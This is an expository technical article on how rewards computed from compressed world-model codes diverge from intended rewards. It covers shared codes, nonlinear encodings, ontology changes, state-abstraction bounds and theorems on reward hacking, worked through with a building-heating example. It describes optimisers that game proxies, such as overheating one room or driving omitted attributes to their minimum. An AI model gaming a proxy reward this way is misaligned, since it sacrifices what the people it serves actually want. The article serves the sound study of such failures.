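# How rewards defined on compressed world models fail: lost detail, nonlinear encodings and changes of ontology

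## World models, codes and rewards defined on codes

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that represents the current state of the system's surroundings and predicts the effects of its actions. A robot can use a world model to test a movement before making it, and a game-playing program can practise on frames that the model generates. Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment that helps a system to understand, predict or decide. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives a narrower definition, under which the internal representation must summarise more of the world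 than the current observation shows, change over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions.

Such a system also needs a goal. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores, the goal is expressed as a reward, a number that measures how good a situation is. Designers intend the reward to depend on the world itself, but the system can compute it only from the summary of the world in its world model. A reward defined on that summary can differ from the one the designers intended.

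### Why a world model has to compress

An agent that is part of the world has to compress its model of the world to some degree, because it is too small to store every detail. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to change. Because the environment contains her, she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. An AI system that runs a warehouse is in Emmy's position, since a complete model would have to describe the system's own processors.

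This argument settles little about how much smaller than the world a system must be. A system could be smaller than the world and still have room for everything its designers care about. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses, makes the stronger claim that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They argue that bigger computers would not close the gap, because the world grows more complex as the computing power in it grows. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this limit by treating the agent as a process that the environment runs, so the environment always has the greater capacity. The rival "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues holds that large models come ever closer to a single underlying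 function that produces reality. If that is right, compression may matter less with each generation of models, though Emmy's problem would never disappear entirely.

Engineers also compress on purpose. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) describes an early system that turned each frame of a video game into 32 numbers. Choosing how much to compress is delicate. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier world models needed different settings for different kinds of game. Strong simplification helps in complex three-dimensional scenes, which contain a lot of detail irrelevant to control, but in games with a static background it can erase single pixels that may matter to the task. The paper's own system, DreamerV3, works with one setting for all tasks.

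### States, codes and the two rewards

A state s is a full description of the world, or of the part that matters to what the designers want. The encoder φ maps each state to a smaller representation, the code c = φ(s). A decoder maps codes back to states or to observations such as images. A world model also has a predictor, which takes a code and an action and returns the next code. A policy is a rule that chooses actions from the information the system has, which here is the code.

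Real encoders usually receive camera images or sensor readings, often a long history of them, rather than the state itself. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, combine the steps from world to observation and from observation to code into a single map from states to codes, written φ. The word "state" can also confuse newcomers to this literature. For example, *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a software platform for such research, calls the encoder's output a "latent state", written s. ("Latent" means that the system infers the quantity and never observes it directly.) Zhu insists on distinguishing the state, which belongs to the environment and changes by the environment's laws, from the code, which the system builds from its observations and which need not correspond one to one with the state.

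The true reward r(s) is the function of full states that expresses what the designers want. The system optimises a proxy reward g(c), which is a function of the code c = φ(s).

DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, is a working system of this kind. Its encoder turns sensory input into a code. A second network carries a memory from step to step, and a third predicts the reward from the code and the memory. The network that chooses actions then learns from imagined 16-step sequences of codes, which the world model generates and scores with its predicted rewards. No new observations enter these sequences, so a fact missing from both the code and the memory cannot affect the score. Hafner and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the code and the memory, and they train the reward predictor on past rewards. Both kinds of training push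 the code to keep what mattered in past experience, but neither does much to preserve a small detail that had no effect on past rewards and has a large effect on later ones.

### A building with one thermometer reading

A simple example makes it possible to do the sums by hand. A building has n rooms of equal size, and the state is the list of their temperatures in degrees Celsius, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). The owner wants every room at 20 °C. The true reward is minus the average squared distance of the rooms from that target:

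r(s) = −[(s₁ − 20)² + … + (sₙ − 20)²] / n

The control system keeps a single number, the mean temperature, as its code:

m = φ(s) = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

and its proxy reward is minus the squared distance of the mean from the target:

g(m) = −(m − 20)²

Both rewards reach their highest value, zero, when all the rooms are at 20 °C, and they are equal whenever all the rooms are at the same temperature. An engineer who tested the proxy in a building with open doors and well-mixed air would therefore find nothing wrong with it.

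The mean is also easy to predict. Suppose that every room loses heat to the outside at the same rate k, that neighbouring rooms exchange heat, and that the heating adds some number of degrees to each room at each step. What one room gains from its neighbour the neighbour loses, so the exchanges cancel in the average. If T is the outside temperature and h the average heating per room, the next mean is

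m + k(T − m) + h

The predictor can compute this exactly, any number of steps ahead, from the present mean and the heating alone, even though the code has dropped nearly everything about the individual rooms.

So accurate prediction is weak evidence about what a code contains. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that returns the same constant for every input, which makes its next code perfectly predictable but useless for any decision. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set two conditions for what they call a faithful world model. Predicting the next code from the present one must give the same result as letting the world advance to its next state and then encoding that state. The map from states to codes must also be injective, meaning that no two states receive the same code. The mean temperature meets the prediction condition but violates injectivity in any building with more than one room.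 Their standard is deliberately independent of any task, so it is stricter than necessary for a given reward. For example, an owner who cared only about the mean would lose nothing if the code kept only the mean.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. A proxy reward may agree well with the true reward in ordinary situations but differ from it in the unusual situations that score highest on the proxy, and optimisation selects those situations.

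Goodhart's law has exceptions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how often the effect occurs. They generated many small artificial environments, drew a true reward for each along with a series of proxies at varying distances from it, and optimised every proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward reached a peak and then fell as the pressure on the proxy grew. The proxies were random blends of two reward functions and did not come from a compressed code, so the percentage does not carry over to world models. The result does show that an imperfect proxy does not always cause this failure, and that the kind of imperfection matters.

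### Shared, stretched and replaced codes

A proxy reward defined on a code can go wrong because different states can share the same code. Suppose a building has two rooms and the code is their mean temperature. The mean is 20 °C when both rooms are at 20 °C, and also when one is at 10 °C and the other at 30 °C, so the proxy reward is zero in both cases. The true reward is zero in the first case and −100 in the second, and the gap grows with the temperature difference between the rooms. The set of all states with the same code is called a fibre, so these two states lie in the same fibre. No choice of g can fix the error, since any function of the mean returns the same value for both states, and no decoder can recover the individual room temperatures from the mean alone.

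Stretched codes can cause problems even when they preserve all the information. Suppose the engineer records each room's temperature separately instead of the mean, but passes each one through tanh((sᵢ − 20)/5), an S-shaped function of a kind common in neural networks, which squashes all values into the range between −1 and 1. Different temperatures still get different codes. A room at 20 °C gets the code 0, so the engineer uses minus the average squared code as the proxy. Like the true reward, it is highest when both rooms are at 20 °C. With both rooms at 26 °C, the true reward is −36 and the proxy is about −0.69. With one room at 20 °C and the other at 40 °C, the true reward is −200 and the proxy is about −0.50. The proxy therefore ranks the second state above the first, although the true reward is much lower in the second.

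This happens because the squashing packs the hot end of the scale into a tiny interval. The code changes by only 0.004 between 35 °C and 40 °C, while near 20 °C the same change corresponds to about a fiftieth of a degree. A proxy that first undid the squashing would match the true reward exactly, so a good g exists here, unlike with the mean. But that proxy would also turn a small error in the code of a hot room into an error of several degrees.

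A torn code is the limiting case of a stretched one. For example, a code could represent a room's temperature as the position of a pointer on a round dial, with a scale that starts at 15 °C and runs once around to just short of 55 °C. Every temperature in that range has its own position, but 15.1 °C and 54.9 °C are only 1/200 of a turn apart, so a small change in the code can represent a change from a chilly room to a dangerously hot one.

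Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately built a code that kept all the information about the state but scrambled its coordinates. They took the true state of CartPole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it, and passed it through an invertible nonlinear transformation. A nonlinear decoder recovered the state completely, but a linear decoder did poorly even before they added any noise.

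When one code replaces another, the trouble lies in the relation between two models, and neither model need be faulty. In this literature, a model's "ontology" means the kinds of things and variables it uses to describe the world. In the 1780s, for example, the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier took heat to be a weightless fluid, soon known as caloric, whose parts repel one another. This theory explained why a cup of tea cools, since the fluid spreads from the hot water into the cooler air, and Sadi Carnot reasoned entirely in its terms when he analysed the steam engine in 1824. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had adopted a theory in which heat is the disordered motion of molecules. Tea still cooled as before, but the new ontology had molecules with various speeds in place of a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. A householder who aimed to keep as much caloric indoors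 as possible would have had to decide what that aim now meant.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, describes a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that warmth is molecular motion. The entry recommends that they keep valuing it under the new description, because warm water is still warm. Most people would make this adjustment without noticing it, but a formula in a computer does not adjust when the model changes. Suppose the building's first model stores every room's temperature in Celsius, and the proxy is minus the average squared distance of the stored numbers from 20. Engineers then install a new model that stores the temperatures in Fahrenheit. Both models predict perfectly and neither has lost any information. The old proxy, applied to the new codes, is highest when every room is at 20 °F, or about −7 °C, where the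 true reward is roughly −711.

Anyone who knows both temperature scales can easily repair the old formula. The repair is harder if the new model describes the positions and speeds of air molecules and has no variable for temperature, because the old formula then has no input. De Blanc (2011) called this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. When an agent upgrades its model, its goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to resolve the crisis before it can plan.

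## When different states share one code

States that share a code lie in the same fibre. In symbols, the fibre of a code c is

F(c) = {s : φ(s) = c}

Each state has exactly one code, so it belongs to exactly one fibre. In the two-room building whose code is the mean temperature, the fibre of 20 °C contains (20, 20), (19, 21), (10, 30), (30, 10) and every other pair of temperatures that adds up to 40. On a graph with one room's temperature on each axis, this fibre is a straight line. The code determines which line the state is on, but not where on the line it is. In a building with ten rooms, nine of the temperatures can vary freely, and the mean then determines the tenth.

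### How well a proxy can do on a fibre

A proxy reward takes a single value on each fibre, so it can equal the true reward everywhere only if the true reward is also constant on each fibre. If it is, a designer can make a perfect proxy by setting g(c) to the true reward's value on the fibre of c. Whether a perfect proxy exists therefore depends only on the encoder and the true reward, not on the amount of training data.

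If the highest true reward on a fibre is b and the lowest is w, any proxy has a worst error of at least (b − w)/2 there. The proxy has a single value v on the fibre, and the distances from v to b and from v to w add up to at least b − w, so one of them is at least half of that. Setting v halfway between them achieves exactly this error. For example, suppose the two rooms never differ by more than 20 degrees. On the fibre of 20 °C, the true reward then runs from 0 for equal rooms down to −100 at (10, 30). A proxy value of −50 is wrong by at most 50, and every other value has a larger worst error.

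Designers usually fit a learned proxy to make the average squared error small, which is a different aim from limiting the worst error. The best proxy by this measure is the average true reward among the states with the given code:

g\*(c) = E[r(s) | φ(s) = c]

For any other proxy g, the average squared error splits into two parts:

E[(r(s) − g(c))²] = E[Var(r(s) | c)] + E[(g\*(c) − g(c))²]

Better training can reduce the term containing g\* to zero. The remaining term is the variance of the true reward among states that share a code, averaged over codes, and only a different encoder can reduce it.

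All these averages depend on which states were common in training. Suppose that, among the training states with a mean of 20 °C, 99 in 100 were (20, 20) and one in 100 was (10, 30). The best proxy value is −1, with an average squared error of 99. Then a new tenant keeps the door between the rooms shut, and half of the states with this mean become (10, 30). The proxy value is now wrong by 1 half the time and by 99 the other half, so the average squared error rises to 4,901, even though the encoder and the true reward haven't changed. Retraining would move the value to −50 and reduce the error to 2,500, the lowest any single value can achieve. A low error on training data is therefore weak evidence that a code will work when different states become common, and a policy optimised on the proxy can itself cause that change.

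### The gap has no upper limit in the building

The building's true reward and its proxy differ by a quantity with a familiar name. Write each room's distance from the target as its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the target:

sᵢ − 20 = (sᵢ − m) + (m − 20)

Squaring this and averaging over the rooms produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term is zero, because distances from the mean always add up to zero. What remains is

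r(s) = −(m − 20)² − V(s), where V(s) = [(s₁ − m)² + … + (sₙ − m)²] / n

The true reward equals the proxy, g(m) = −(m − 20)², minus V, the variance between the rooms. The proxy is therefore never lower than the true reward, and when the rooms differ, it is higher by exactly V.

With the two rooms at 20 − d and 20 + d degrees, the gap is d², which is 100 for d = 10 and 10,000 for d = 100. The formula has no upper limit, and although no room can be colder than −273.15 °C, that still allows a gap of up to about 86,000 in this building.

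An engineer who knew the average variance at each mean could subtract it from the proxy to get the proxy with the lowest mean squared error. But if the average variance is the same at every mean, this correction lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking of the codes doesn't change and no decision improves.

Many useful rewards have fixed limits, and for them "arbitrarily" wrong means wrong by as much as the scale allows. Suppose the owner scores the building by the share of rooms between 18 and 22 °C, a number from 0 to 1. The engineer's proxy is 1 if the mean lies in that range and 0 otherwise. At (10, 30) the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0, which is the largest error possible on this scale. No proxy can guarantee an error below 1/2 on this fibre, and the engineer could guarantee 1/2 without an encoder by always answering 1/2.

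The size of a gap also depends on the units. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 multiplies the gap by 1,000 but changes no decision. A gap's importance depends on its size relative to the range of the true reward, or to the differences between the agent's options.

Bounded errors can still build up over time. A reinforcement-learning agent usually maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with the discount γ below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the sum is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. An error of 1 at every step adds up to the same totals.

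### Which details a code may drop

A code that gives the right reward for the present state can still mislead an agent about what to do next. Suppose the engineer adds the variance, so the code is now m and V. The true reward is g(m) − V, so the system can compute it exactly. For two rooms, this code determines the two temperatures but not which room has which. The states (10, 30) and (30, 10) share a code, and both have a true reward of −100.

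Now suppose that only the left room has a heater, which can add 10 degrees, and ignore other flows of heat. Heating turns (10, 30) into (20, 30) and raises the true reward to −50. It turns (30, 10) into (40, 10) and lowers the true reward to −250. The system should heat in the first state but not in the second, but a policy that depends only on the code has to act the same way in both.

The study of which states an agent may treat as one goes by the name of state abstraction. Two conditions together make the grouping safe. For any two states in the same fibre, and for every action:

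- the reward is the same;
- the probability of moving into each fibre is the same.

The two states may lead to different next states, as long as the codes of those next states have the same probabilities. Computer scientists call this kind of grouping a bisimulation. Li, Walsh and Littman call it a "model-irrelevance" abstraction in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006).

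Induction on the number of steps left shows that the conditions suffice. With one step left, the best achievable reward is the same throughout a fibre, because the rewards are. With two steps left, the best achievable reward is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate reward and the chances of reaching each next fibre are the same across the fibre, and the value is constant on each next fibre. The argument repeats for any number of steps, so the best action never depends on a detail that the code has dropped.

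The answer also depends on the available actions. Suppose the building's rooms were identical and each had a heater, and the system could choose to heat either the colder room or the warmer one. The mirror-image states (10, 30) and (30, 10) would then lead to mirror-image results, and the code consisting of m and V would meet both conditions.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Few practical encoders meet the two conditions exactly. Devidze's (2024) thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives a bound for encoders that nearly meet them. In the thesis, a teacher redesigns rewards so that an agent learns faster. For large tasks, the teacher works on an abstract version whose states are codes. The abstract reward for each code is the unweighted average of the true reward over the states that share it, so rare states count as much as common ones.

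Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between two states in the same fibre under the same action. Let ε_T be the largest difference in their transitions, which is the sum, over all fibres, of the differences in the probability of landing there. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the total discounted reward that the agent loses by relying on the codes is at most

2ε_R/(1 − γ)² + γε_T R_max/(1 − γ)³

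The thesis prints the transition term at half this size, but the preceding step of its proof gives the value shown here. The theorem also requires that averaging the transitions over each fibre and then spreading them out again changes them very little.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the reward term because it arises twice. A reward error of ε_R at every step can make the estimated value of an action wrong by ε_R/(1 − γ). An agent comparing two actions may therefore underrate the better one and overrate the worse one, each by this amount. It can repeat this mistake at every step, which brings in the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

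For rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.01 and no transition error, the bound limits the loss to 2 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 200, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway.

The weakness is in the proof, not the code. If the transitions between fibres agree exactly, a policy produces the same sequences of codes, with the same probabilities, in the world and in the abstract task. Its true and abstract totals then differ by at most ε_R/(1 − γ), and the best policy in the abstract task falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With ε_R = 0.01, this is 0.2 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. Small differences in reward within fibres are therefore fairly harmless if the transitions agree.

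Transition errors are more dangerous. The same direct argument gives them a term of γε_T R_max/(1 − γ)². With ε_T = 0.01, this is 0.9 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, but 99 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. Small transition errors can cause real losses. For example, two machines with the same code might each earn a reward of 1 per step, but one never fails and the other has a 0.5% chance per step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.99, the sound machine is worth 100 and the faulty one about 67, although their rewards are identical while both run.

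A code can also violate the conditions badly and still be useful. In one of Devidze's experiments, an agent moves along a line from 0 to 1 and must pick up a key near one end and carry it to a goal near the other. The teacher designed rewards on a coarse code that divides the line into stretches of length 0.05 and records whether the agent has the key, which makes 40 codes. One move covers about 0.075, or one and a half stretches. Two positions at opposite ends of one stretch therefore usually land in different stretches after the same move, and ε_T is close to its maximum of 2. Bounds of this kind are uninformative here. Even so, agents learned much faster with the designed rewards than with the original one, under which they did not learn the task at all. The agents chose their actions on a finer grid than the rewards used, and a reward that favors roughly the right direction is enough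 to guide an agent along a line.

### Models that only need to get values right

Bisimulation asks that the code support correct predictions of the reward and of the next code. A planner can often manage with less, because it uses these predictions only to compute how valuable each action is. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a definition. It rests on the Bellman update, the basic step of most planning methods. Given a policy π and a function v that estimates how good each state is, the update computes a new estimate:

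new estimate for s = r(s, π(s)) + γ × (expected v of the next state)

Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A model can be value equivalent to the true environment and still be wrong about what will happen. Suppose an erratic boiler leaves a building's mean temperature, m, at 18 °C or 22 °C with equal probability, while the model predicts exactly 20 °C. If v is m, the expected value is 20 in both cases, so the error has no effect. But if v is −(m − 20)², the true expected value is −4 and the model's is 0. Each function added to the set adds a constraint, so a larger set leaves fewer acceptable models.

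Grimm and colleagues argue that a system with limited capacity should use it to represent whatever affects values. They say this principle explains successes such as MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games and video games using its own model. The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), adds that older methods of learning models were designed without regard to how the models would be used, so the models may represent irrelevant parts of the environment.

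The value equivalence principle depends on which values the designers choose. If those values are computed from a proxy reward, a model can be value equivalent while dropping every detail that matters only to the true reward. A planner that uses the proxy will still score perfectly on it, and no test of value equivalence on the proxy will reveal the loss.

### How much a single reward puts into the code

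Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured how much of a task ends up in a code under different training targets. The experiments used a world model in the style of DreamerV3. Four quantities drift slowly over time, and a fixed formula draws them into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The image also contains a distractor, a pattern that varies strongly and has nothing to do with the task. The information about the four quantities is present in the image, since a linear readout recovers them from it with an R² of about 0.85. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.)

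The model also had to predict a training target from its code. After training, Vakalis froze the model and fitted a linear readout to the code to test what it held. When the target was a fixed weighted sum of the four quantities, the readout recovered the quantities with an R² of only 0.099 and the sum with an R² of 0.487. When the targets were all four quantities, the R² for the quantities rose to 0.765. When the target was a reward tied to the distractor, the readout recovered the distractor with an R² of 0.874, so the training signal was working.

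The single target and the full target also differed in format, so this comparison alone does not establish the cause. Vakalis varied the number of independent weighted sums from one to four and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The code came to hold as many of the quantities as there were sums. Giving a single target more weight did not add any quantities to the code, and shuffling the targets among the training examples removed the effect. When the targets went through the part of the model that predicts values, the counts were the same on average over three training runs, though one run with two targets gave a different count under some thresholds.

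When a linear code stores only one weighted sum of four quantities, the states that share a code value form a fibre of the same shape as for the mean temperature. The sum is fixed, and three other numbers can vary freely. If the true reward depends on those three numbers, it can differ widely between states with the same code value.

Vakalis notes that this does not refute value equivalence, which allows any set of value functions, including a large and varied one. The count also applies only to linear targets. Predicting a single nonlinear reward can require a model to keep more information. For example, the building's true reward is one number, but each room's temperature affects it separately, so a model would need to keep more than the mean to predict it well.

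The paper first appeared in July 2026 as *The Rank-One Corner*. Its abstract claimed that the number of dimensions in the training objective, rather than the model's capacity or its observations, determines how much of the task the code represents. The later version limits this claim to details that nothing else in training puts into the code. In a separate control task where four quantities were clearly visible in every frame, models kept all four whether they trained with no reward, one reward or a family of rewards, because training the code to reconstruct the image had already supplied them. The single-reward model also achieved at least 90% of the family-trained model's total reward in every paired run.

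Models trained on reconstruction and prediction can miss a detail even when it is recoverable from the data. In an exploratory experiment, Vakalis hid a number that controls how strongly each value of a signal depends on the one before. The number can't be read from any single frame, but a simple statistic of successive frames recovers it with an R² of 0.81. The readouts could not recover it from any of five models trained only to predict what comes next. Knowing the number would have improved their prediction score by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added the number as a training target, one model learned it with an R² of 0.78. Another memorised its training examples instead, but increasing the target's weight tenfold fixed this.

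This matters for rewards because how much a detail affects prediction can be very different from how much people care about it. For example, a slow gas leak changes almost nothing in the next camera frame.

Chance also affects which details a code keeps. In a further test with a different hidden quantity, Vakalis trained 20 models with the same design, data and training time, and the quantity became readable in nine of them. An engineer could not have told from the specification which models would keep it. All these environments are artificial and the models small, and a linear readout can miss information that a code stores nonlinearly. The experiments measured what codes contain, not the harm done by optimising a reward defined on them.

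### A good code for one reward can be useless for another

If the building's owner cares only about the mean temperature, a code that records only the mean determines the reward exactly. This code also meets both conditions for safe grouping if the outside temperature is constant and the system controls only the average heating.

A second owner stores musical instruments and wants all the rooms to be equally warm, whatever the temperature, so this owner's reward is −V, where V is the variance between rooms. Suppose V is unrelated to the mean temperature across the training states. The best proxy in mean square is then a constant, and its mean squared error equals the variance of the reward. Every code gets the same score, so the proxy cannot help a policy choose between actions, even though the same encoder was flawless for the first owner.

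Engineers who design codes for robots make this kind of choice deliberately. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, point out that a robot crossing a room needs the layout and the movements of objects, but not the colour of the walls or the texture of the sofa. General-purpose image encoders record such details anyway, and a world model built on these encoders wastes capacity predicting them. The paper's system, TC-WM, compresses the output of such an encoder into a smaller code. The paper defines a code as sufficient if the robot's own physical state, such as the positions of its joints, can be predicted from it as well as from the full history of images and actions.

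Fu and colleagues report better predictions and more precise control than existing methods across nine tasks, so dropping detail can help. But if a robot should also leave the furniture clean, a stain on the sofa matters, and it is a change in the kind of texture that the code may omit. TC-WM might still keep the stain, because part of its code also serves to reconstruct the original image features, but the definition doesn't require it to.

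In its navigation tasks, the system plans by encoding a picture of the goal and looking for actions that bring the predicted code as close as possible to the goal's code. This closeness acts as a proxy reward, and every state that shares the goal's code gets a perfect score. If stained and clean sofas share a code, a tidy room with a stained sofa scores as well as the same room with a clean one, even if the goal picture shows a clean sofa.

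A system that has to serve many different rewards can drop fewer details. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) proves that the action values for enough different reward functions uniquely determine the world's transition probabilities, except for a set of rewards with zero volume. Action values measure how good each action is in each state, and a model that got all of them right would also be right about how the world changes. The result assumes exact values and a world whose states are already given, so it does not establish how many rewards a learned encoder would need. Vakalis's sweep showed a similar effect on a small scale, with each independent target adding one more quantity to the code.

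## What happens when the proxy reward is optimised

A proxy reward can be badly wrong about some states without doing harm, as long as the agent never brings those states about. Suppose every room in the building starts at 10 °C, and a central boiler warms all of them equally. A controller that maximises the proxy heats every room to 20 °C, which raises the true reward from −100 to 0. The proxy would give too high a reward to a building with one cold room and one hot one, but this boiler can't produce that state.

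### One heater for the whole building

Now suppose that only one of the n rooms has a heater, and ignore any flow of heat between rooms. Adding x degrees to that room raises the mean to 10 + x/n, so the proxy reaches its maximum of zero at x = 10n, when the mean is exactly 20 °C. The heated room is then 10n − 10 degrees too hot, and the other n − 1 rooms are still 10 degrees too cold. The true reward is

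−[(10n − 10)² + 100(n − 1)] / n = −100(n − 1)

This is −300 for four rooms and −9,900 for 100 rooms. Leaving the heater off would have kept it at −100. With four rooms, the two rewards change like this as the heater runs:

| Degrees added | Mean (°C) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 10 | 12.5 | −56.25 | −75 |
| 20 | 15 | −25 | −100 |
| 30 | 17.5 | −6.25 | −175 |
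| 40 | 20 | 0 | −300 |

Both rewards rise over the first 10 degrees. After that, the proxy keeps rising but the true reward falls. An engineer who tested the controller only briefly would see both rise. In a building with 100 rooms, only the first 10 of the 1,000 degrees increase the true reward.

Maximising the proxy in the larger building requires heating a room to 1,010 °C, which no real heater could do. If the heater could warm the room to only 40 °C, the true reward would be −103, barely worse than before. The harm depends on what the agent is able to do as well as on the proxy.

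If every room had its own heater, all states with a mean of 20 °C would get the same proxy reward, and other factors would determine which one the controller chose. For example, a small charge for electricity could lead the controller to put all the heat into the room with the heater that is cheapest to run.

### Omitted attributes and shared resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied when this kind of loss is unavoidable. In their model, a state is a list of L attributes, and the true reward is a person's utility, which rises with each attribute. Raising any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy reward rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the others. The robot gradually changes the world until the proxy approaches the highest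 value that the resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small numerical example of the effect. Utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. A robot that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so utility is about 4.25.

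Lowering the floor for beauty (y) makes the result much worse, because beauty can fall as far as its floor allows while happiness (x) can never exceed about 4.32. With a floor of −10, the robot drives beauty down to −10 to gain less than 0.1 in happiness, and utility ends near −5.7. With a floor of −100, utility ends near −95.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. For any level of utility u, consider all the states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors. This set must be compact for every u, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not extend indefinitely in any direction. Someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually run out of resources or reduce utility below u. If the condition holds, then for every proxy of this kind and every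 u, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually pushes utility below u. If the condition fails, there is at least one proxy for which this guarantee does not hold.

The proof uses the same trade as the first theorem, in which the robot lowers an omitted attribute to raise one in the proxy. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. The robot can still make the trade from that state, reaching a new state with a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u. The new state's utility must therefore be below u, so a robot that fully optimises the proxy has to leave the set of acceptable states.

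Neth also gives a case where the condition fails. If the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5 and utility is x + 2y, each unit of y always adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the resource, so a robot that maximises y alone is right to sacrifice all of x. Unlimited loss requires trades that start out worthwhile but stop being so as an attribute grows, because each further unit adds less utility or uses more of the resource.

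### How far the premises hold

The model assumes that every attribute draws on the same resources, which is a strong assumption. It fits the building with one heater if the attributes are the closeness of the mean temperature to 20 °C and the evenness of the rooms, because that heater can bring the mean closer to 20 °C only by making the rooms less even. A central boiler removes this conflict. The model also excludes the many details that a code drops but that do not compete with the proxy. For example, a code may omit the colour of the walls, but a heating controller gains nothing by changing it.

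The premise that more of everything is better is easier to relax. Temperature violates it, since a room can be too hot, but closeness to a target temperature satisfies it. Neth points out that the first theorem only requires the proxy to increase with its own attributes, so it also covers a proxy that people chose because it used to correlate with what they wanted.

Neth has two objections to the main theorem. First, floors may be high enough to prevent harm. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, optimising happiness alone raises utility from 4 to 4.25, even though the compactness condition holds. Second, the condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some value, every state within the resource limit is at least that good, and the set of these states is unbounded because the condition ignores the floors. The theorem therefore does not cover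 the share of comfortable rooms, which lies between 0 and 1, although a proxy for it can fail completely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example has a similar limitation. A recommender system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Whichever two attributes went into the proxy, utility ended below its starting value. However, negative values also count towards the limit of 100 when squared, so utility can never fall below −20 and the example shows overoptimisation but not unlimited loss.

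Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that full optimisation leaves the world worse than it began, even if utility has a lower limit. Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the condition gives designers a concrete question to ask about a particular proxy. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 3, utility starts at 6. No feasible state without beauty has utility above 4.25, so designers should expect harm.

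All these results assume that the robot optimises the proxy completely, and they do not predict how soon the true utility will start to fall.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that would be safe however hard an agent optimised them. They call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. Write J_g(π) and J_r(π) for the expected totals of the proxy and the true reward under a policy π. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

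J_g(π) > J_g(π′) and J_r(π) < J_r(π′)

Suppose the controller in the four-room building can either leave the heater off or add 10 degrees. Adding 10 degrees gives a higher value of both rewards, so the proxy is unhackable on this pair of policies. If the controller can also add 40 degrees, the proxy becomes hackable, because going from 10 degrees to 40 raises the proxy reward from −56.25 to 0 but lowers the true reward from −75 to −300.

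Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including policies that select actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy reward is unhackable only in two trivial cases. In the first, the proxy or the true reward ranks all policies equally. In the second, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

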